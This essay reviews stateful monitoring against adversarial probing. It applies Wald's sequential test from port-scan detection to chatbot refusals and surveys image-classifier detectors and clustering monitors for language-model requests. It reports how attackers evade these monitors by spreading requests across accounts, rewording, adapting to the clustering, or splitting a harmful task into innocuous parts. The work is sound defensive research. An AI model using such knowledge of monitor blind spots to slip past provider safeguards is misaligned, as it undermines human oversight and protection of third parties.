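A provider that counts an account's refused requests has to decide how many justify action. Network security researchers faced much the same question about port scans more than twenty years ago. A port scanner contacts one address after another on an organisation's network, looking for a machine to attack. A single failed connection is weak evidence of scanning, because an honest visitor can also try an address where nothing answers, perhaps through an outdated link.

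Early detectors mostly counted how many addresses each source contacted. Snort, for example, flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds, which caught some busy honest visitors and missed slow scanners. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) instead measured how often a source's connections failed. Most of a scanner's connections fail because it doesn't know which addresses are in use, whereas honest visitors usually know the address they need.

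### Wald's test

Their method uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. For each outside source, it compares the hypothesis that the source is scanning, $H_1$, with the hypothesis that it is honest, $H_0$. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome, success or failure, of the source's first connection to the $i$-th different address. After $n$ addresses, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(Y_i \mid H_1)}{P(Y_i \mid H_0)}$$

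Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of an honest source's connections succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. A scanner's connection is therefore four times as likely to fail as an honest source's, so each failure multiplies $\Lambda$ by 4 and each success divides it by 4. Repeat attempts to the same address don't change $\Lambda$.

After each outcome, the test flags the source if $\Lambda$ has reached an upper threshold $\eta_1$, clears it if $\Lambda$ has fallen to a lower threshold $\eta_0$, and otherwise waits for more evidence. To get a false-positive rate of about $\alpha$ and a recall of about $\beta$, Wald set

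$$\eta_1 = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \eta_0 = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 99%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row bring $\Lambda$ to 64, which is below the upper threshold, and a fourth brings it to 256, which crosses it.

The upper threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as an honest source to produce any series of outcomes that ends in a flag. Even if the test caught every scanner, it would therefore flag at most one honest source in 99.

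### What the test caught

Jung and colleagues ran the test on a day of recorded traffic from each of two research institutes. At the larger, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test flagged all 122 scanners that the laboratory's own detector, Bro, had caught. Bro flagged a source only after it had contacted 20 addresses, while the new test needed an average of four. The table compares three detectors on the laboratory's traffic, excluding worms (programs that spread by themselves).

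| Detector | Recall | Share of flagged sources that were scanners | Average addresses contacted before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The recall figures are biased in favor of the new test. Only 121 of the 813 scanners came from Bro's list. Jung and colleagues labelled the others as probable scanners because at least 80% of the addresses they tried had failed to respond, which is almost exactly the criterion the test uses. They acknowledge that this argument is nearly circular. The gain in speed is better supported, since it also appears among the scanners that Bro had found independently. Faster detection was also valuable to the laboratory, which reported that attackers usually broke into one of its machines within hours when its blocking of scanners failed, compared with days or weeks when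 the blocking worked.

The test wrongly flagged 1.2% of the honest sources that had contacted at least four addresses (33 of 2,811), close to the 1% it was set for. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers, which visit many sites automatically, or proxies, which pass on many people's traffic from a single address. The online shop resembles a proxy because all its customers reach the model through one account. A provider that tested the shop's account as if it were one person would mix one man's refused requests with thousands of honest ones, and might either miss him or block the whole shop.

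### The same test for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of ordinary users' requests and 40% of probers' requests, and one user in 10,000 is a prober. These figures are invented. A refusal multiplies the odds that a user is probing by 0.40/0.02, or 20. An accepted request multiplies them by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after $r$ refusals and $a$ acceptances they are

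$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 20^{r} \times 0.612^{a}$$

| What the provider has seen from one user | Probability that the user is probing |
|---|---|
| One refusal | 0.2% |
| Two refusals | 3.8% |
| Three refusals | 44% |
| Four refusals | 94% |
| Four refusals and four acceptances | 69% |
| One refusal and one acceptance | 0.1% |

Each refusal multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the fourth is no more suspicious in itself than the first. Because the probability starts at one in 10,000, it takes several refusals before it rises steeply.

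The last two rows show what happens when a prober uses several accounts. If someone makes eight requests from one account and the chatbot refuses four, the provider can be fairly suspicious. If the same person spreads the requests evenly over four accounts, each account has one refusal and one acceptance, and the probability that it belongs to a prober is about 0.1%. The provider records the same eight outcomes either way, but when they are spread over four accounts, they are strong evidence only if it links the accounts.

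Refusals alone are a poor basis for linking accounts. Among 10,000 ordinary users who send two requests each, about 390 will have one refusal and one acceptance. If the provider mistook any four of these 390 for one person, that person would also appear 69% likely to be probing. The provider needs other evidence that the accounts belong together, such as a shared payment card or requests with the same aim. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every address as a separate source. They did not try to detect scans spread over many addresses, though they suggested that a later step might combine several weak signals.

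Another weakness is that an accepted request always counts in the user's favour, even if it got past the chatbot's defences. The port-scan test has the same flaw, because a scanner that finds a working machine gets credit for a successful connection. The flaw is tolerable when the detector needs only a few failures and the attacker needs many attempts, but it is worse for a chatbot, because one success may be all the attacker wants.

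Jung and colleagues also stopped checking a source once the test had cleared it, which was reasonable for a single day's traffic. A chatbot account can last for years, so the provider would have to restart the test periodically, and each restart would add another chance of falsely flagging an honest user.

### Rare attackers

Wald's thresholds do not depend on how rare attackers are. With the threshold of 99, the chatbot test would flag anyone with two refusals in a row, and only about one in 26 users flagged this way would be a prober.

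People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive.

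Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught all of those and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected that staff would soon stop responding to them. The traffic figures were his assumptions, but whenever attacks are rare enough, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching a few more attacks does.

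The port-scan results looked good partly because scanning was common. Of the sources that contacted at least four addresses at Lawrence Berkeley, about five in six were scanners, worms or other attackers. If only one source in 10,000 had been a scanner, fewer than 1% of the flags would have been correct at the same false-positive rate.

The chatbot's provider can compensate by raising the upper threshold. To be at least 90% sure that a flagged user is probing, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 instead of 99, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly one in 90,000. By Wald's formula for the average length of the test, a prober would then send about 12 requests before being flagged, instead of about five, and more than half of the 12 would be accepted.

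The provider will rarely know the base rate, since it has counted only the probers it has caught. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of probing after four refusals in a row is 99%. At one in 100,000 it is 62%, and at one in a million, 14%. A wrong base rate can therefore change the result a lot, but it is fairly easy to make up for, because one more refusal multiplies the odds by 20, which more than offsets a tenfold error.

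### When refusals come in runs

Wrongly assuming independence can do much more damage. The calculation multiplies the factors, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent of each other for a given type of user. But honest users are probably refused several times in a row, like the virologist in the earlier example.

Suppose an ordinary user still has a 2% chance of a first refusal, but after each refusal the chance that the next request is refused rises to 50%. The probability of four refusals in a row is then $0.02 \times 0.5^3$, or one in 400, instead of about one in six million. If each request from a prober still has an independent 40% chance of refusal, the likelihood ratio for four refusals falls from 160,000 to about 10. The probability that the user is probing falls from 94% to 0.1%, so almost everyone the original test flagged after four refusals would be an ordinary user.

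Jung and colleagues recognised that their formula would not hold if the outcomes of connection attempts depended on one another, and that they would then need the joint probability of the whole series. They expected failures to follow failures in practice, which shortens the time to a decision but also raises false alarms sooner for honest users who have a run of bad luck.

Refusal rates can also change. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services on many networks come and go, so an honest visitor may try one that worked yesterday and fail to connect. A chatbot's filter changes too. If a stricter version refuses 10% of ordinary requests and 60% of probers' requests, each refusal multiplies the odds that a user is probing by only 6, and four in a row raise the probability to about 11%.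 A provider that tightens its filter must therefore re-estimate both rates, or it will flag many honest users.

### Images that are too alike

Port-scan detectors look for failed connections, while the detectors developed to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, look for similar pictures. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers often has to send thousands of slightly altered copies to find changes that work. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this series of near-copies, because attempts to recognise a single altered picture had mostly failed.

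Their detector keeps a history for each account. A neural network $E$ turns every picture into an embedding of 256 numbers, and its training places a picture close to rotated, shifted or brightened versions of itself. For a new picture $x$, the detector finds the 50 closest pictures in the account's history, $x_1, \ldots, x_{50}$, and flags the account if their average distance from $x$ is below a threshold $\delta$:

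$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_j) \rVert < \delta$$

Chen and colleagues chose $\delta$ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a standard collection of small photographs sent in random order. They then ran two well-known attacks. Both always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 detections over 14,720 pictures and the other 6,377 over 325,200. If the provider closes an account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one mislabelled picture. Both attacks triggered a detection about every 51 pictures. This is almost as often as possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its history after each detection.

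This defence makes an attack expensive only if accounts are expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that an attacker can easily open more of them, so their detector, *Blacklight*, compares each picture with earlier ones from every account. To do this quickly, it reduces each picture to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, takes every short run of neighbouring values, and converts each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The 50 largest numbers form the fingerprint. Near-copies share most of their runs and so most of their fingerprint, while unrelated pictures share almost none. *Blacklight* flags a picture if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of a single earlier picture.

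With that threshold, the false-positive rate was below 0.1%. *Blacklight* detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tried on four kinds of image classifier. It caught four within two to seven images on average, and the fifth, a slower-moving attack, within 19 to 48. When it rejected every flagged image, no attack succeeded within 100,000 images. Against the detector from Chen and colleagues, 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded if the attacker continued after each detection.

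That comparison puts the older detector at a disadvantage, since it relies on closing accounts and by design can flag only about one picture in 51. But it does show that a record shared by all accounts is useful in practice, because opening a new account no longer gives the attacker a fresh start.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later found that adaptive attackers could defeat both detectors almost every time.

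Researchers also measured the false-positive rates on favourable traffic, using streams of harmless pictures drawn from collections of unrelated photographs. A security camera, however, may send hundreds of nearly identical frames. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the order of the classifier's answers to distinguish such a camera from an attacker. An attacker chooses each picture in response to earlier answers, so the answers are related over time, while a camera's frames don't depend on the answers. In their tests, adding this check kept false positives to at most 6%, against 42% for an existing detector, and still caught all the standard attacks.

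A stricter threshold would also avoid flagging the camera, but it would miss more attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on what such detectors can catch. These limits depend on how the detectors measure similarity and on the pictures they receive.

### What changes with language

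An attacker who wants a mislabelled picture that still looks like the original has to keep each attempt close to it, so the attempts resemble each other. The man who wants the woman's address has no such constraint. His stories about a birthday present and a torn label have the same purpose but few words in common. Fingerprints like those in *Blacklight* have long helped find copied program code and spam, because copies keep most of their wording, but they would not connect these two messages.

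Developers of semantic caches have faced the same problem. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question means the same as an old one. *MeanCache* (2024) reports that keyword matching often misses such questions, so newer caches compare embeddings. The errors these caches make are also relevant to detection. *MemBoost* (2026) warns that a cache may treat two different questions as the same because they look alike.

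Caches save money because honest users repeat each other and themselves, but this repetition can cause false alarms in a detector based on similarity. About 31% of the ChatGPT requests examined for *MeanCache* resembled an earlier request from the same user. A detector that flagged every such resemblance would wrongly flag nearly a third of ordinary requests, while Chen and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with images. The amount of repetition also depends heavily on the type of work. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives cache hit rates, the share of requests that a stored answer can serve, of 55% for writing code and 12% for general conversation. A threshold that suits a chat service could therefore overwhelm a programming service with false alarms.

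Timing is also less useful for detecting probing with language than with images. A camera's images don't depend on the classifier's answers, but an honest customer, like a prober, rewords her question in response to the agent's reply.

Detectors also have fewer attempts to work with when the target is a language model. Most attacks on image classifiers needed hundreds or thousands of attempts, so a detector could use the first few as evidence and still stop the attack. A person who probes a language model may succeed on the ninth attempt. The detector from Chen and colleagues needs 50 earlier requests for comparison, so it could not flag any of the man's twenty.

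It should help to combine the two older methods by grouping similar requests and then using refusals to judge whether each group is suspicious. Hundreds of the shop's customers ask where their parcel is, and the agent answers nearly all of them. Far fewer ask for another customer's address, and the agent refuses most of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a related combination, grouping requests by meaning across accounts and adding up signs of suspicion within each group. Combining the older methods would still wrongly flag the customer who asks five times for her own address, if the agent refuses her each time.

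## A monitor that groups similar requests across accounts

The shop could connect the man's twenty conversations by grouping similar requests across accounts and judging each group as a whole. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests arrive, early enough to refuse a request. They designed it for attackers who divide a harmful task among many accounts. Six months later, Sabolić and colleagues built a filter with a very similar design and tested it on thousands of variations of a single request, which is closer to what the man does.

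### From a request to a cluster

Each new request goes through five steps. First, a standard monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is very high, the system refuses at once. Second, an embedding model converts the request and the conversation before it into a list of numbers, $e_t$.

The third step looks for similar earlier traffic. The monitor keeps that traffic in clusters, and each cluster $j$ has a centroid $c_j$, roughly the average of its members' embeddings. The nearest cluster, $j^\star$, is the one whose centroid gives the largest product with $e_t$:

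$$j^\star = \underset{j}{\arg\max}\; (e_t \cdot c_j)$$

The dot means that the monitor multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. For lists of length 1, the total is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the total for the nearest cluster is below a threshold $\tau$, the request starts a new cluster with its embedding as the centroid. Otherwise, the request joins the nearest cluster, and the centroid moves slightly towards its embedding.

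Fourth, the monitor stores suspicious requests in the cluster with their scores and drops exact copies. Fifth, it works out whether to call a second language model. One request can trigger the call by itself if its score is high but falls short of refusal. A cluster can also trigger it. If the stored scores, from highest to lowest, are $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \ldots$, the condition is

$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \cdots + s_{(k)} \ge \theta$$

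and each of these $k$ scores must also exceed a minimum. Brown and colleagues set the limits using traffic that they kept out of the tests.

The second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious entries from the cluster, then allows or refuses it. Its instructions are to look for a coherent attack across sessions and to give less weight to repetition within one session.

The method is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each new request with the cluster centroids instead of with every stored conversation. If a provider has a million stored conversations in 10,000 clusters, checking a new request takes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Grouping all the conversations from scratch would take about 500 billion.

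### Three accounts and one address

Suppose the man writes to the shop from three accounts, as the brother, the courier and the neighbour. For simplicity, each embedding has two entries. The shop already has a cluster of ordinary parcel questions with centroid (1, 0), and $\tau$ is 0.9. The standard monitor refuses a request that scores 0.8 or more. The second model reads a cluster when its three highest scores total at least 1.2 and each is above 0.3.

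| Account | Embedding | Suspicion score | Similarity to parcel questions | Similarity to the new cluster | Sum of scores in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.45 | 0.60 | opens it | 0.45 |
| Courier | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Neighbour | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.35 |

All three scores are well below 0.8, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time would let every request through. The neighbour's message raises the sum above 1.2, and the second model then reads three messages that give different reasons for wanting the same woman's address. It can refuse the third, but the first two have already reached the agent, and if either of them worked, the sender already has the address.

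The result depends on where the embeddings fall. If the courier's message had been grouped with the ordinary parcel questions, which it resembles in wording, the new cluster would have held two entries summing to 0.95, and the second model would not have read them.

### Tests on divided attacks

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues wrote a program that divides a hacking exercise among agents in separate accounts. The exercises are puzzles like those used in security competitions, and the monitor's policy treated them as forbidden for the test. The researchers mixed the resulting conversations with records of harmless coding agents and web chats, with either ten or a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation. They ran 50 attack tasks five times, each time with a new sample of harmless traffic. Both the new monitor and the standard one used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge,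 so a better judge cannot explain the difference in their results.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

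Recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. This measure is generous because an attack counts as caught even if the refusal comes near the end. The false-positive rate is calculated per conversation, not per request.

Clustering helps moderately in both mixes, but the task gets harder as harmless traffic grows. With ten harmless conversations per attack conversation, the monitor could reach 87.2% recall with about 3% false positives. With a hundred, it could reach 85.0% recall with 4.30% false positives. Brown and colleagues say the advantage over the standard monitor also narrows with more traffic, but this can't be checked from the table because its rows compare the monitors at different false-positive rates.

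One reason for the difficulty may be that the rule for calling the second model adds up a cluster's highest scores without regard to the cluster's size, so a popular subject can pass the threshold by chance. If one harmless request in a hundred scores above 0.4, and three such scores trigger a review, a cluster of 30 harmless requests has about a 0.3% chance of triggering one, but a cluster of 300 has about a 58% chance. With ten times the traffic, the monitor may therefore depend mostly on the second model to tell attacks from popular subjects.

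Even the heavier mix is easy compared with real traffic, where attacks are presumably much rarer. In the example Brown and colleagues give, there are 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the total number of attack conversations. With rarer attacks, an even smaller share of the refusals would be correct, which is the base-rate problem Axelsson described.

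The harmless records may also have been unusually easy to clear, because most come from general programming and web tasks, which look less like hacking exercises than a security team's daily work does. The second model's instructions include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

### Time to detection and delay

A divided attack does its damage in stages, so Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful turns an attacker completed before the first refusal. With a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation, the 99th percentile of this count was 25.4 turns for the clustering monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. The difference of about 30% matches the paper's headline claim of earlier detection, but it describes the slowest detections, not the typical case. The researchers also scored every missed attack at its full length, so a monitor that misses fewer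 attacks looks faster even if it takes just as long to detect the attacks it catches.

For about 99% of requests, the clustering monitor took hardly any longer than the standard one. The rest had to wait for the second model. Honest users whose work resembles an attack presumably have to wait more often than average.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They sent more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They had far more help than an outsider would, because a dashboard showed them the suspicion score and cluster of each request, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

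The monitor's earlier design had two main faults. It could split an attack between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and it could keep doubtful entries in a cluster's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it draws on several related clusters for each request and shows the second model only the most suspicious distinct entries.

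The monitor flagged 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. With only 29 sessions, a monitor that misses one such session in ten would still catch them all about 5% of the time.

The red-teamers also tried ordinary jailbreaks. The monitor was not built to catch these, but it caught many of them because people kept reusing variants of the same attack, even after changing user names. It flagged harmful requests more often when more related activity had built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose as the preceding text grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, then levelled off.

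This is some of the most direct evidence that a record of other sessions helps a monitor notice adversarial probing. But the second model's instructions already said that repetition across sessions is stronger evidence than repetition within one, so part of the contrast may come from the instructions rather than from anything about attackers. Brown and colleagues also didn't randomly assign the amount of related activity. A session with a lot of it probably came late in a red-teamer's efforts, when the requests may have been more blatant or the monitor's version newer.

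This comparison doesn't include harmless users. If twenty students on a security course ask about the same exercise, related activity builds up in their cluster too. A rise in flagging is useful to the extent that flagging rises faster for attackers than for students like these.

### Thousands of variations of one request

Sabolić and colleagues kept the scoring, the embeddings and the clusters, but changed two later steps. A cluster goes to the second model once it has five distinct requests, however innocent they look. If the second model judges the cluster harmful, the filter blocks every later request that joins it, whereas Brown and colleagues' second model makes a fresh decision about each request it reviews.

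The researchers chose 35 harmful requests, most of them hard to get past a filter, and ran two existing automated attacks. The first, a search that Davies and colleagues had used against Anthropic's classifiers, was allowed up to 250,000 attempts per request. The second, PAIR, uses a language model to revise its attempts and was allowed up to 9,600. The only feedback either attack received was whether the filter had blocked each attempt.

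| | Filter that judges each request alone | Filter with clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the search by Davies and colleagues | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Clustering works against both attacks because they depend on many similar attempts and on feedback from the results. Once the filter blocks a cluster, it blocks every further attempt that falls in it, so the attacker can no longer tell a better attempt from a worse one. Clustering also limits attacks that rely only on the number of attempts. A third attack, which sent up to 4,800 independent attempts without using the results of earlier ones, fell from 60% success to 11%.

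For each of ten easier requests, the filter blocked the cluster within the first five attempts, and the search by Davies and colleagues then did not succeed within its limit of 30,000 attempts. A threshold of five could stop the man in the shop example well before his twentieth attempt, if his requests fall into one cluster.

The automated attacks mostly changed the text around a harmful request and either left the request itself unchanged or garbled it slightly, so their attempts had a lot in common. The man rewrites his whole message each time. The 0% and 9% are therefore likely to be better than the same filter would achieve against a person who invents a new story for every attempt.

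In the table, an attempt counts as a success if the filter let it through, whether or not a model would then have given a harmful answer. The attacks ran without any harmless traffic, so the filter's clusters contained only attack attempts. Sabolić and colleagues measured false positives in separate runs, after filling the clusters with 20,000 harmless requests.

### Choosing the settings

Setting the threshold $\tau$ involves a trade-off that designers of the image detectors also faced. A low threshold merges unrelated harmless requests into large clusters that the second model may block, which raises the false-positive rate. A high threshold splits an attacker's attempts among many small clusters, few of which reach five members. Sabolić and colleagues used 0.6.

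The researchers varied the number of requests needed for a review from 2 to 20. Larger values greatly reduced calls to the second model but left the false-positive rate about the same. This suggests that waiting for more evidence does little to protect harmless users if the second model misjudges that evidence.

Better instructions for the model that judges single requests helped more. Tuning PAIR raised its success from 9% to about 26%, or 49% with ten times as many attempts. The researchers then rewrote the judging model's prompt, and the tuned attack's success fell to 0% on the 15 harmful requests they tried, without more false positives. So the 9% in the table depends on how both the attack and the defense were tuned. The results also show that a monitor that clusters requests still needs a good single-request filter.

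Sabolić and colleagues built a second version that compares requests by their wording, by a short summary of what the user wants, and by the internal numbers of a model trained to recognise harmful requests. A request joins a cluster if it is close enough on any of the three. In the shop, the brother's and the courier's messages might both be summarised as requests for another customer's address, which would connect them even if they had few words in common. This version also reduced the success of Davies and colleagues' unmodified search to 0%. It is the more promising design for the man's case, though the experiment used automated attacks and did not test stories like his.

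Attacks adapted to the clustering defences brought the attack success rate back up to as much as 100%. One kind of adapted attack also roughly doubled the share of harmless requests that the main version of the defence blocked.

Sabolić and colleagues caution that they tested their own implementations, which used general-purpose models with written instructions, and that providers may have stronger classifiers trained for the task. They also note that defences that link requests by something other than similar embeddings may not share the weakness. Only one of the 35 harmful requests concerned chemistry or biology, where providers' filters are strictest. They did not measure how much computing was required.

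### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The two papers' findings are closer than their titles, one of which says that such monitoring "catches" attacks and the other that clustering "won't prevent" them. Both papers report that clustering improves on a monitor with no record of other conversations when the attacker does not adapt to the clustering. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor does not solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from it. Sabolić and colleagues call stateful defences promising.

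The improvements differ in size because the attacks differ. In the heavier test by Brown and colleagues, which used divided tasks, recall rose from 55% to 65.8%. Sabolić and colleagues tested variations of one request and cut the attack's success rate from 77% to zero. Such variations resemble each other, but the parts of a divided task may share little beyond their purpose, so grouping them provides less evidence. The result from Sabolić and colleagues is more relevant to adversarial probing in the sense of repeated variations.

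The results for adaptive attackers do not necessarily conflict, because the two papers measure different things. Brown and colleagues report how many sessions the monitor flagged, which was 82% in one group even though the red-teamers could see its internal scores. Sabolić and colleagues test whether at least one of thousands of attempts succeeds. If each session has an independent 82% chance of being flagged, an attacker who opens ten has about an 86% chance that at least one goes unflagged. An unflagged session need not be a successful attack, but a persistent attacker could still have a high chance of success when the monitor flags most sessions.

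Clustering would probably stop many attackers who don't know about it, including users of ready-made attack programs, and make others work harder. It should not be a provider's only protection against an attacker who has studied the design.

### What it costs harmless users

The rise in the share of harmless requests blocked, from 0.35% to 3.5%, may be a bigger obstacle to using such a filter than the adaptive attacks are. Out of a million harmless requests, the filter with clusters would block 35,000 instead of 3,500. The true share could be higher, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline requests, such as role-play and mild profanity, from their harmless traffic.

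Anthropic's experience suggests what refusal rate a provider can accept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. That rate and the computing power they needed limited how widely Anthropic could use them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the improved version refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clustering filter's 3.5% is about nine times the first figure and 70 times the second. The comparison is unfair to the clustering filter in one respect, because Anthropic's classifiers were specially trained and cover a narrow set of subjects. Still, a provider would probably have to close most of this large gap before letting clusters block requests.

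Much of the harm to legitimate customers may come from blocking whole clusters. A customer who sends 100 harmless requests a month would have 3.5 blocked on average, but the blocks fall unevenly. Most customers may have none, while someone who asks about a subject in a blocked cluster can lose access to that subject altogether.

Clusters on popular subjects also get more reviews. In the design Sabolić and colleagues tested, the second model reviews a cluster when it reaches 5 members and, if it allows the cluster, again at 11, 23, 47 and so on. A cluster of 1,000 harmless requests has therefore had eight reviews. If each review had an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the cluster would have about an 8% chance of being blocked by then. The second model also reads only eight requests, starting with any that the first model blocked. This helps it find attacks, but in a large harmless cluster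 those eight may be the least typical, so a few mistakes by the first model could lead the second to block the whole cluster.

Grouping requests differently might help. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an embedding model to place the parts of a divided harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second embedding model, not trained on this task, acts as a check so that harmless users with a shared interest don't look like one attacker. The system caught more than 76% of harmful aims absent from its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. These rates are far better than those from either clustering study, although the tests aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues used divided tasks written by language models, and they too had removed harmless requests that a safety model flagged.

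A provider can also choose a milder response than refusal. OpenAI already does this with a simpler record, which counts activity by account instead of clustering requests. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, some GPT-5.6 models may temporarily run extra safety checks on all of the account's requests, including those on other subjects. These checks can delay answers, and new risky activity extends the period of extra checks. A security researcher may therefore wait longer for answers to unrelated questions, but usually still gets them.

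OpenAI had earlier planned to move from account-level checks to request-level ones in most cases. It explained in *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its GPT-5.3-Codex programming model, that not every legitimate user would want to join the programme that exempts approved security professionals. It still used at least some account-level checks for the later GPT-5.6.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards would send suspicious requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It accepted far more mistakes in biology than that average suggests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the filter and cut the number of biology requests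 sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

A false-positive rate of a few percent can therefore be acceptable, depending on what happens to the people affected and how much harm a missed attack could do. A clustering monitor that slowed a request down or passed it to a weaker model would do less damage when it mistook interest in a popular subject for an attack. It would also do less to a real attacker, who would still learn from every attempt if he could see which requests had triggered the change. Neither clustering study tested this kind of response.

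## Attacks split across sessions and identities

The man asks for the same woman's address in all twenty messages, so a monitor that groups them can find the same forbidden aim in each. Other attackers never state a forbidden aim. Suppose a burglar wants to know when the shop's warehouse is empty. He asks in one message when the last van leaves, in another when the collection desk closes, and in a third whether staff work on public holidays. Honest customers ask these questions too, so the agent answers all three, and the burglar combines the answers.

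*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives a real example of a decomposition attack. Before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a man asked ChatGPT about things such as the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

### How decomposition differs from probing

Probing usually produces refusals, but a decomposition attack may produce none. A test that counts refusals, like the one adapted from port scans, would then count every answered question as evidence of honesty. Grouping requests by meaning also works less well against these attacks, as the tests of the clustering monitor suggested.

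In one respect decomposition is harder for the attacker. Someone who probes needs a single success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Someone who splits a task into $n$ necessary parts needs an answer to all of them, and the defender only has to stop one. If each part independently gets an answer with probability $a$, the whole task succeeds with probability $a^n$. With six parts and $a$ at 80%, that is about 26%. If the attacker can try each part up to $R$ times, the probability becomes

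$$\left[1-(1-a)^R\right]^n$$

Two tries per part raise it to about 78%. An attacker who splits a task and retries its parts therefore avoids much of this disadvantage.

### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Splitting a task makes sense only if weak models without safeguards can't do it and a strong model refuses when asked directly. Brown and colleagues found that most existing test questions didn't meet both conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known set about dangerous knowledge, without refusing.

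They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions to be harder and more dangerous. They kept a question if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. In the paper's main text, 4,800 candidates fell to 4,042, then 1,227, and finally 50 biology questions. An appendix lists 7,500 candidates, so about 1% or less survived. The resulting set, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, also includes 15 cybersecurity questions. It is almost entirely synthetic. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and agreement among models, including GPT-4.1, replaced expert review of the answers.

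GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, but a weak model that split them into parts for GPT-5 got about half of them right.

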